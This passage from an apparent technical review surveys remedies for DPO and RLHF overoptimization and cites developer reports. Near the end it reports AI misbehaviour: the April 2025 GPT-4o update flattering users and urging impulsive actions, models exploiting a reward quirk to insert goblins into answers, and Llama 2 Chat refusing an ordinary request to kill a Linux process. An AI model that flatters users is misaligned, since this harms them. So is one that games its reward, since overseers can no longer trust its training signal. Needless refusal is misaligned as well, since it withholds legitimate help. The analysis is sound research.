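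Label smoothing therefore gives the loss a finite target, while correction compensates for wrong labels but makes the lack of a finite target worse. Chowdhury and colleagues report that their corrected loss was more robust to noisy labels than ordinary DPO and label smoothing, both in generating positive film reviews and on the Helpful and Harmless dialogues. This suggests that when many labels are wrong, compensating for them matters more than providing a finite target.

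Developers can also use both changes in RLHF when they train the reward model. Smoothing with ε = 0.1 gives a single label a target reward gap of log 9, or about 2.2. Zhu and colleagues' iterative data smoothing is a related method that gradually replaces the hard labels with the reward model's predicted probabilities.

### Tied pairs

If single labels make DPO overconfident, it should learn strong preferences even between equally good responses. Chen and colleagues tested this on Chinese-to-English translation with BLOOMZ-mt, a 7-billion-parameter model. The model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic metric scored them. The translations with the highest and lowest scores formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair.

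A DPO model trained only on clear pairs gave most new tied pairs a preference probability close to 0 or 1. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the difference in implicit reward on new pairs at β = 0.1.

| Training | Clear pairs | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on clear pairs | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO on clear and tied pairs | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| Rao–Kupper version, clear and tied pairs | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
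| Davidson version, clear and tied pairs | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

A difference of 13 corresponds to a predicted preference of more than 99.999%. This is overfitting in the textbook sense, since the metric scored the translations almost equally.

Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better translation marked as chosen, made the model less confident and reduced translation quality at nearly every KL divergence. The researchers then replaced Bradley-Terry with two older statistical models that allow ties. In one of them, the Rao–Kupper model, a response wins with probability σ(d − α), where d is its implicit reward minus the other response's. With α = log 3, two responses with equal implicit reward tie half the time. Training on a tie pulls d toward zero instead of favoring either response.

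Both versions matched the quality of DPO trained on clear pairs, but at a lower KL divergence. Results were similar for Pythia 2.8B on Reddit summaries, where the researchers had to identify ties by their small margins under an earlier DPO model. Teaching the model which preferences are weak therefore removed unnecessary movement away from the reference policy. It did not raise the best quality, so overconfidence probably did not limit that quality.

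### A separate β for each pair

Ordinary DPO uses the same β whether two responses differ by a dangerous error or only slightly in style. He et al. had three language models judge the size and certainty of the difference in each of their UltraFeedback pairs. They gave each pair its own β, from 0.03 for uncertain differences to 0.3 for large, certain ones.

At the start of training, a pair with β = 0.3 has ten times the weight of one with β = 0.03. Once both margins pass about 10 nats, the pair with the smaller β has more weight, because it needs a much wider margin to reach the same predicted probability. The method therefore emphasizes clear preferences early, but a long enough run would still push the doubtful pairs further apart.

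The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | DPO with the best single β | Best set of per-pair β values | Random β for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 7.45% | 7.55% | 6.02% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 41.08% | 42.15% | 39.35% |
| Mistral 7B | 32.57% | 31.23% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.80% | 34.19% | 32.02% |

The researchers selected the best version of each method on the same benchmark, and the per-pair method had more versions to choose from. Its average was still slightly below ordinary DPO's. The judgments carried useful information, since random values did worse in all three models tested. But a well-chosen single β did about as well, which gives little support to the idea that DPO declines because it treats all pairs alike.

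### Reward distillation and ratings

According to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, RLHF avoids infinite margins because developers underfit the reward model, which therefore gives finite scores. Reward distillation, which Fisch and colleagues proposed, tests this by training a policy to reproduce those finite scores without reinforcement learning. Its loss for a pair is

distillation loss = (r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) − β · margin)²

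The target margin is the difference between the reward model's scores, divided by β. For the Linux pair, scores of 1.5 and 0.7 give a target of 8 nats at β = 0.1. A policy that met this target for every possible pair of responses would be RLHF's optimal policy. Training on recorded pairs alone doesn't determine the policy's probabilities for other responses, but a reward model can also score new responses.

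Fisch and colleagues' distillation method can train against one reward model or several, to allow for errors in any one of them. They report that distillation was more robust than DPO when the preference data had a different distribution from the test data. This result is consistent with the underfitting argument, but it doesn't show that underfitting is the cause, because a reward model also generalizes differently from a policy. A more direct test would be to distill from an underfitted reward model and a fully fitted one with the same architecture.

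Ratings offer another source of finite gaps. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, used the scores that GPT-4 had given to UltraFeedback responses. They compared three ways to use them:

- **Distilled DPO** trains only on the ratings, with the distillation loss above. If the chosen response's rating is 1 point higher, the target margin at β = 0.1 is 10 nats.
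- **ML-RDPO** adds that loss to the ordinary DPO loss. Its target is also finite.
- **RDPO** subtracts a multiple of the rating gap from β times the margin inside the DPO loss. A larger gap therefore demands a wider margin, but a single label still has no finite target.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B, and measured win rates against GPT-4 on two benchmarks, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. RDPO did best in three of the six tests, and ML-RDPO also did well. In every test, the methods that used only ratings or only preferences, including DPO, IPO and Distilled DPO, did worse than the best method that combined the two.

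RDPO beat Distilled DPO even though RDPO keeps the infinite target and Distilled DPO removes it. This is evidence against the infinite target being the main cause of DPO's problems. But in a further experiment, a penalty on extreme values in RDPO's loss improved the results for Llama and Mistral, which gives some support to the argument for finite targets. Tuning may also have affected the ranking. With the chosen settings, Distilled DPO's target was almost identical to ML-RDPO's, but Distilled DPO used a learning rate ten times smaller than most of the other methods.

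Ratings can be wrong too, and the errors do more harm when training relies heavily on the ratings. Viano and colleagues swapped the two ratings in 10% or 30% of the pairs but left the preference labels unchanged. Llama's results quickly got worse when RDPO subtracted four times the rating gap, but the swaps made almost no difference when it subtracted the gap itself.

### Six losses with similar peaks

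IPO was designed to stop margins from growing without limit. If that growth causes the decline in quality, IPO should reach a higher peak than DPO or avoid the decline. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested this by comparing six losses from one family. Each is a function of z, which is β times the margin.

| Loss | Formula | Effect on a wide margin |
|---|---|---|
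| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + e^(−z)) | Widens it ever more slowly |
| Exponential | e^(−z) | Widens it ever more slowly |
| Savage | 1 / (1 + e^z)² | Widens it ever more slowly |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − z) | Leaves it unchanged |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − z)² | Leaves it unchanged |
| Squared (IPO) | (z − 1)² | Narrows it |

In the three-response simulation from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, the first three losses led to a policy that always gave the same response, as the theory predicts. The researchers then trained language models to summarize text, with an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the gold judge. For each loss, they tried many values of β and two learning rates, and tested a checkpoint every 2,000 steps up to step 20,000.

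With all six losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. The peak win rates were similar and occurred at similar KL divergences, but the best β differed. The squared and truncated quadratic losses did best near β = 1, and the others mostly near 10, although the paper also gives a value of about 1 for DPO. The losses also performed similarly in a second test, in which PaLM 2 judged 2,000 summaries. Tang and colleagues conclude that choosing the right β matters more than choosing the loss.

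Part of the difference in β follows from how the losses behave near z = 0, where training starts. Each loss is approximately a constant plus a linear term that favors a wider margin and a squared term that limits it. These two terms balance at a margin of 1/β for the squared loss and 2/β for DPO, so DPO needs about twice the β to limit the margin equally. The difference grows at wider margins, where the squared loss narrows the margin and DPO does not.

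This is the strongest evidence against the claim that IPO's finite target prevents overoptimization. It suggests that IPO declined less in the earlier summarization experiments mostly because it stayed closer to the reference policy. The experiments cover only summarization, so IPO may still help where tuning β is impractical or training runs much longer.

All six losses also penalize the policy for moving away from the reference model, but only on the recorded responses. Their penalty is similar to a squared penalty on log-ratios, which Tang and colleagues show has the same gradient as the KL divergence when the responses come from the current policy. In the summarization runs, the losses' penalty tracked the KL divergence closely when β was large, but less closely when β was small and the policy moved far from the reference model.

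### Holding up the chosen response

If DPO gets worse because probability moves to responses outside the dataset, keeping the chosen responses likely should help. The simplest method adds a supervised loss, −log π(chosen|x), which trains the model to imitate the chosen responses as well as prefer them. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, using Llama 2 70B Chat's own correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems. The model initially solved 55.6% of the test problems. One round of DPO raised this to 61.8% without the added loss and to 73.1% with it.

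An 11-point gain is large, but mathematics is a favorable case because the chosen solutions are known to be correct, so imitating them does little harm. In open-ended tasks, the same loss can train the model to imitate mediocre answers that were preferred only because the alternatives were worse.

DPO-Positive, from *Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024), acts only when the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference policy. It replaces the margin in the DPO loss with

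margin − λ · max(0, log [π₀(chosen|x) / π(chosen|x)])

In the Linux example, two policies had the same DPO loss of 0.37, although the first made the useful reply more likely and the second made it less likely. With λ = 5, DPO-Positive leaves the first loss at 0.37 but raises the second to 1.46. But it also penalizes the harmless drops in the preferred reply's probability that are normal after imitation training.

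A gentler method, DPO-Shift, multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a factor f slightly below 1. Lowering both responses' log-ratios equally then raises the loss, whereas in standard DPO it leaves the loss unchanged. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B for one pass on UltraFeedback and scored them on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, with GPT-4o as the judge.

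| Factor f | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| 1 (ordinary DPO) | 6.51 | 6.88 |

At f = 0.95, the model's perplexity on held-out chosen responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO, so each token of those responses was on average about four times as likely. Likelihood displacement had largely disappeared, but neither model's MT-Bench score improved at this setting. Displacement was therefore probably not what limited DPO's performance in this experiment.

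Other settings brought small gains. Llama improved by about 0.2 points at f = 0.8 and 0.9, and Qwen reached 7.04 when f rose gradually from 0.95 to 1. The researchers also report that DPO-Shift beat DPO in direct comparisons when f was close to 1. But they gave their judge the dataset's chosen response and asked it to consider how close each answer came to it, which favors a method that keeps chosen responses likely.

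Lowering f also weakens the preference signal. Yang and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, the chosen response's probability rises and the margin shrinks in proportion to 1 − f. At f = 0.5, the model imitated the chosen responses but learned less about what made the rejected ones worse. At f = 1.05, Llama soon produced unreadable text.

### Holding up the reference policy's responses

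Keeping the chosen responses likely still leaves the rest of the policy's output unconstrained. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (Jiang, Huang and Wei, 2024) adds a loss term that also keeps the reference policy's training data likely.

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, propose a similar loss, with responses from the reference policy in place of its training data:

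loss = log [1 + π(rejected|x) / π(chosen|x)] − λ · average of log π(y|x) over responses y from π₀

The second term becomes infinite if the policy assigns zero probability to a response that the reference policy can produce, so a single label can no longer reduce a response's probability to zero. With two responses, a uniform reference policy and one label favoring A, the optimal policy produces A 95% of the time at λ = 0.1 and 75% at λ = 1.

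The paper also tests a second loss, which moves the predicted preference toward a weighted average of the label and the reference policy's preference. Like IPO, this loss has a finite target and depends only on the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. With Pythia 2.8B on the Helpful and Harmless dialogues, both losses had better win rates than DPO and IPO, as judged by GPT-4. Only the first loss acts to keep up the probabilities of other responses, so that feature cannot explain the whole improvement.

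Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*, constrain the network's internal representations instead of its probabilities. They argue that "Hi there" and "Good morning to you" share few tokens but mean nearly the same thing, whereas "Hit there" resembles "Hi there" only in spelling. Their method trains two small networks to distinguish the policy's representations from the reference policy's, and penalizes the policy when the networks can tell them apart. The paper reports consistent gains on AlpacaEval 2. But the representations come from the recorded responses, so the method does not directly check what the policy writes.

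### New responses during training

The most direct remedy for poor coverage is to compare responses that the policy itself generates. Online DPO's 6-point advantage in Swamy and colleagues' experiments is stronger evidence that poor coverage is a cause than the result of any change to the loss, although they attribute the advantage to judging being easier to learn than writing.

Sampling new responses does not prevent every failure. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiments, the models became less likely to refuse even when trained on pairs of their own responses. Those responses came from the starting policy, before training changed it, so their age may have mattered as well as the similarity of the two responses in each pair.

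Replacing only the chosen responses takes fewer resources. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. Ordinary DPO used the original UltraFeedback pairs. For the next model, the researchers sampled several responses from the starting model and replaced the original chosen response with the one that the Skywork reward model scored highest. They then repeated the process with samples from this improved model and trained it further.

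| Comparison | Win rate of the first model |
|---|---|
| One round of better responses against ordinary DPO | 52.7% |
| Two rounds against one round | 52.1% |
| Two rounds against ordinary DPO | 58.6% |

The gain from one round is small. The model with two rounds also had more training, so its larger gain does not come from better responses alone.

Repeated rounds also weaken the constraint on the policy if each round uses the latest policy as its reference. With a fixed reward r, the optimal policy after one round is proportional to π₀ · exp(r/β). After t rounds, it is proportional to π₀ · exp(t · r/β), the same as after one round with β/t. Three rounds at β = 0.1 therefore allow as much movement as one round at β ≈ 0.033.

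In online DPO, a learned reward model usually labels the new responses, so its mistakes enter every round and make the method vulnerable to the reward overoptimization that affects RLHF. New human labels would correct such mistakes but cost much more.

### Shorter training

Early stopping and fewer passes through the data help both DPO and RLHF. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, extra passes lowered DPO's win rate. Tang and colleagues found that shorter training can partly replace a larger β. In their graphs, runs with neighboring values of β fell on one curve, so stopping a run at the right step could give the same KL divergence and win rate as changing β slightly. Extreme values were still harmful, because the policy soon moved too far from the reference policy at β = 0.01 and stayed too close to it at β = 100 to reach the best results.

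Stopping training at the peak can help much more in RLHF. In Ono and colleagues' experiments with Pythia 1B, reinforcement learning lost most of its gains after the peak, while DPO kept most of them. But finding the peak requires a trustworthy judge during training, because neither held-out preference loss nor the proxy reward is a reliable guide to where it is.

Shorter training helps, but this does not identify the cause, because it limits memorization, the growth of margins toward infinity, the shift of probability to responses outside the dataset, and the exploitation of a reward model. The timing of DPO's declines is more informative. They occur within the first pass through the data, which suggests a cause other than memorization.

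### Better reward models

Experiments that reduce the effect of reward model errors test whether those errors cause the decline in RLHF. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained several reward models on the same data and optimized against a cautious combination of their scores. One version used the lowest score, and another subtracted a penalty when the models disagreed. A response that exploits an error in one model then gains little if the others don't share it.

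The experiments followed Gao and colleagues' design, with and without 25% label noise. With best-of-n sampling, the cautious scores nearly eliminated overoptimization and improved performance by up to 70%. With PPO, they reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without lowering performance. These results are strong evidence that errors in individual reward models cause much of the overoptimization.

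Ensembles do not remove errors that all their members share. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles did better than single reward models, especially when their members came from separate pretraining runs, but that some forms of reward hacking survived because all the models made similar mistakes. PEPO applies ensembling to DPO, using several policies instead of reward models.

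Developers can also update the reward model as the policy changes, by collecting new human labels on the policy's latest responses and retraining on them. To avoid paying for new labels, Ackermann and colleagues give more weight to the original comparisons that resemble what the current policy writes, then retrain the reward model and the policy. They report better results than standard RLHF on summaries and chatbot answers, which supports their explanation of overoptimization in RLHF. Reweighting still needs some recorded responses that resemble the new ones, and if there are none, only new labels can help.

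The table lists where each remedy can act. Researchers have not tested every remedy in both methods.

| Remedy | DPO | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing, noise correction, ties or ratings | Yes | Yes, in training the reward model |
| Keeping chosen responses likely | Yes, mainly where few answers are correct | Rarely relevant, since the second stage trains on new responses |
| Reward distillation | Yes | No, it replaces the second stage |
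| New responses scored by a fixed reward model | Yes, but it adds the risk of reward overoptimization | Already part of the method |
| New human labels on the policy's responses | Yes | Yes, by retraining the reward model |
| Early stopping | Yes | Yes |
| Reward-model ensembles | Only if reward models label or score the responses | Yes |

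## Reports from developers of released models

Developers of released models use several of these remedies, and some have published their settings and reasons. Their reports cover larger models and datasets than most of the experiments above. But developers rarely publish failed runs, so their reports usually show which problems they guarded against, not how often those problems occurred or how severe they were.

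### Llama 3: formatting tokens and an added likelihood term

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained models with up to 405 billion parameters. After pretraining, Meta ran six rounds of further training. In each round, annotators compared responses from recent models, and Meta used a reward model to choose the best of 10 to 30 responses to each prompt. Meta fine-tuned the next model on the chosen responses, then trained it with DPO, using β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵.

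Meta made two changes to the DPO loss. First, it left out special formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends a response, after observing that including them could make a model repeat itself at the end of an answer or stop abruptly. Meta hypothesized that this happens because the tokens appear in both the chosen and rejected responses, so the loss pushes their probability up and down at once. For example, DPO makes the end marker more likely after the chosen response and less likely after the rejected one. The model uses the same weights in both cases, so either push could affect when it stops in other responses.

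The second change was to add 0.2 times the supervised loss on the chosen response. Meta said it did this to preserve formatting and to keep the probability of chosen responses from falling. A similar term had helped considerably in the mathematics experiments with Llama 2. Meta doesn't report a comparison with and without the term, so we can tell that it took likelihood displacement seriously, but not whether displacement had made a Llama model worse.

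Meta trained its reward model on all the preference data collected so far, but used mainly the latest batches for DPO. As a precaution against poor coverage, this kept the responses in the DPO data similar to those the current policy generates. For both kinds of training, Meta kept only pairs in which annotators had marked the chosen response as "better" or "significantly better", and discarded pairs rated closer than that.

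Meta also tried PPO and found that DPO needed less compute and performed better, especially at following exact instructions. Ivison and colleagues, by contrast, found a small advantage for PPO. The results may differ because fresh comparisons in every round gave Meta's DPO training some of the benefit PPO gets from sampling its own responses.

### Tülu 3: too much training

*Tulu 3* (2024) provides stronger evidence because it also reports settings that made the model worse. Its developers at the Allen Institute for AI trained an early version of the model on UltraFeedback and averaged its benchmark scores. They started from their previous model's settings, which *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023) lists as three passes through the data, β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷.

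They also tried length-normalized DPO. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this variant as dividing each response's log-ratio by the response's length before computing the loss. This prevents small changes over many tokens from adding up to a large implicit reward for a long response.

The division also changes the scale of β. For two responses of 250 tokens each, β = 5 in the normalized loss has the same effect as β = 0.02 in the ordinary one, so it constrains the policy less than an ordinary β of 0.1. Predicting a label with 90% probability takes a total margin of 110 nats, compared with 22 nats at an ordinary β of 0.1.

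| Training | β | Learning rate | Passes | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | – | 55.7 |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 46.8 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 15 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.7 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 56.1 |
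| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 57.3 |

With three passes at the higher learning rate, the model scored worse as β fell, losing nearly 9 points at β = 2. At β = 15, it only matched its starting score. Cutting training to one pass at β = 5 raised it 1.6 points above the starting score.

Repetition alone does not explain the damage, because three passes at a fifth of the learning rate also improved the model. Multiplying the number of passes by the learning rate gives a rough measure of total training. In units of 10⁻⁷, this is 5 for the best run in the table, 3 for the run with the lower learning rate, and 15 for the run that scored 53.4. The low score at the largest value fits the simulated-judge experiments, in which quality fell as the policy moved too far from its starting point. But the developers report only one score per setting, with no KL divergence or held-out loss,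 so we cannot tell whether the model memorized the data or shifted probability to unrecorded responses.

The table also doesn't show that length normalization is better than ordinary DPO. The developers tried ordinary DPO with only one setting, which used three passes, and then tuned the normalized version further. Ordinary DPO scored higher than two of the five normalized runs.

The final models used the normalized loss with β = 5 and were trained for one pass over the preference pairs. The 8-billion-parameter model used more than 270,000 pairs and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the 70-billion-parameter model used more than 330,000 pairs and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷. For the larger model, the better learning rate depended on the data. The higher rate scored 72.7 and the lower one 71.2 with one mixture of pairs, but the lower rate did better with the final mixture, scoring 74.4 compared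 with 71.1.

In another experiment, the developers enlarged UltraFeedback without adding prompts. Each of its 64,000 prompts has four responses, which can form six pairs. Using nearly all of them increased the dataset to 383,000 pairs, but the average score stayed about the same, and results on three benchmarks got slightly worse. Adding pairs with new prompts did help. This agrees with Ackermann and colleagues' suggestion that DPO may overfit to recurring prompts, although the extra pairs also reused the same responses.

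PPO's average was slightly lower than DPO's on the same prompts. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO took 4 hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as much machine time. The developers chose DPO because it used less machine time. They had not tuned the reward model, so they had not shown that PPO's best result was worse.

### Olmo 3: the amount of data as a stopping point

The same institute's later report, *Olmo 3* (2025), again describes length-normalized DPO with β = 5 and a single pass. For most pairs, the developers took the chosen response from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, without asking anyone to compare the two. This method comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), whose experiments used β values of 5 and 10 and learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷.

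The developers tuned the number of preference pairs along with the learning rate. In their tests, scores on AlpacaEval and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rose until the model had trained on about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs. After that, more pairs did not help or made the scores worse. Scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, had not yet leveled off when the other two began to fall.

As in the summarization experiments, the decline came within a single pass through the data. Because scores on different benchmarks peaked at different points, no stopping point was best for every skill. The final datasets had up to 260,000 pairs, more than the number at which two of the benchmarks peaked. In the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, DPO raised the average of ten benchmarks from 70.1 to 72.7 but lowered the score for following exact instructions from 77.9 to 75.9. The developers chose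 checkpoints using benchmark results and their own trials of the models.

One of their experiments is relevant to Meta's added likelihood term. An early version of the reasoning model scored 70.3 on average. Training it to imitate the chosen responses lowered its score to 64.5, while DPO on the same responses paired with worse ones raised it to 72.9. The developers think the chosen responses were weaker than the examples the model had already learned from. The result illustrates the risk of adding an imitation term when the chosen responses are mediocre, although the experiment tested imitation alone rather than as a small term inside DPO.

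Like Meta, the developers wanted a clear difference in quality within each pair. When they updated an older dataset with stronger models and a better judge, the average score of their model for ordinary chat did not improve (55.4, compared with 55.5 before). They suspected this was because both responses in a pair were now usually good. Adding weaker models and always rejecting the worst response raised the score to 57.4. They also removed chat pairs whose responses differed in length by more than 100 tokens, to keep DPO from teaching the model to write longer answers.

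### Developers' choices in 2026

*Ministral 3* (2026) explains why the French company Mistral replaced ordinary DPO with online DPO, in which a reward model ranks two new responses to each prompt. Mistral found this especially important for preventing faults such as answers that never end, and reports that it matched human preferences significantly better than offline training. A recorded dataset can teach a model to avoid endless answers only if it contains some, whereas online training can penalize them when they appear. Using a reward model also introduces the risk of reward overoptimization.

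Other developers still use offline DPO because it is cheap:

- *Thomson* (2026) describes two stages of DPO as a low-cost preparation for reinforcement learning. Where a group of tasks needs help with instructions or formatting, the developers add a supervised term, as Meta did.
- *OffSeeker* (2026) describes a research agent trained on about 21,000 pairs to avoid the cost of online reinforcement learning. Its developers compared whole attempts at a task and kept only pairs in which the preferred attempt had a strictly higher score.
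- *Davinci-Tool* (2026) reports DPO for a 30-billion-parameter model that uses software tools. The developers made four passes over the examples for imitation, but only one over the 1,150 preference pairs, at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶.

These choices show that developers still use offline DPO, often before or after other training, but they are not evidence of how often it overfits.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

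Reports about optimization against a learned reward rarely include the measurement that would identify reward overoptimization. Bai and colleagues (2022), who trained an early assistant at Anthropic, did include it, in a graph reproduced in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half, then optimized the policy against the first model and used the second as a check. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model no longer carried over to the second.

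OpenAI has published no such graph for its best-known failure of this kind. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fueled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

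OpenAI trains these models by reinforcement learning on a weighted combination of reward signals. The GPT-4o update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the problem because it can favor agreeable answers. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), had attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

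OpenAI's automated evaluations of the new model generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive results, so it released the model. Two days later, it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests, allow concerns about behavior to block a release, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some models early.

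This account is evidence that the reward was a bad proxy for quality, because training rewarded signs of user approval and the model became worse by OpenAI's own standards. It does not establish reward overoptimization. Showing that would require comparing proxy reward and quality at several checkpoints from the same run.

The new weights could have caused the problem even without excessive training. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.4, while user feedback gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If feedback has 20% of the weight, the honest reply scores 0.9 overall and the flattering one 0.5. At 70%, the honest reply scores 0.65 and the flattering one 0.75. A policy trained with the 70% weighting would learn to flatter from the first update, and stopping earlier would only make the effect smaller.

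The user trial also makes this case harder to compare with Gao and colleagues' experiments, where the policy exploited differences between a learned reward and the judge that had supplied its labels. Real users seemed to like the new model, so much of the error may have come from treating immediate approval as a measure of a good answer, rather than from a reward model mispredicting that approval. OpenAI does not say how it turned the button presses into a reward.

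Sycophancy alone does not point to RLHF either. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports experiments with Olmo 3's DPO settings, which involve no reward model to exploit. In these experiments, the trained model's sycophancy followed the difference between the two models that had written the chosen and rejected responses.

### The goblin reward of 2026

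A later case links a reward to a behavior more clearly. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for the "Nerdy" personality, a playful style that users could select. This personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, which works out to about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

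To find the cause, OpenAI compared outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that contained neither word. The Nerdy reward tended to score the outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets. During training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without the Nerdy instructions as in responses with them, although the reward applied only when the instructions were present.

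This account is better evidence of a faulty reward than the GPT-4o one, because OpenAI identified a specific feature that the reward favored and tracked its spread during training. But OpenAI does not report how overall quality changed as the reward rose, or whether a model trained on preferences produced the reward. The case shows a policy exploiting a quirk in its reward, but it does not show the rise and fall in quality that Gao and colleagues measured.

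OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and it used the words even more often, although it never had that personality. OpenAI found many examples of them in the data GPT-5.5 had learned to imitate, and notes that outputs from reinforcement learning can also enter preference data. A model trained with DPO on such data could pick up a habit that began with another model's faulty reward.

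This makes it hard to trace a released model's fault to one training method. For example, Llama 2 Chat refused to explain how to kill a Linux process. Lambert attributes such refusals to the developers' data guidelines and the model's system prompt as well as to RLHF.
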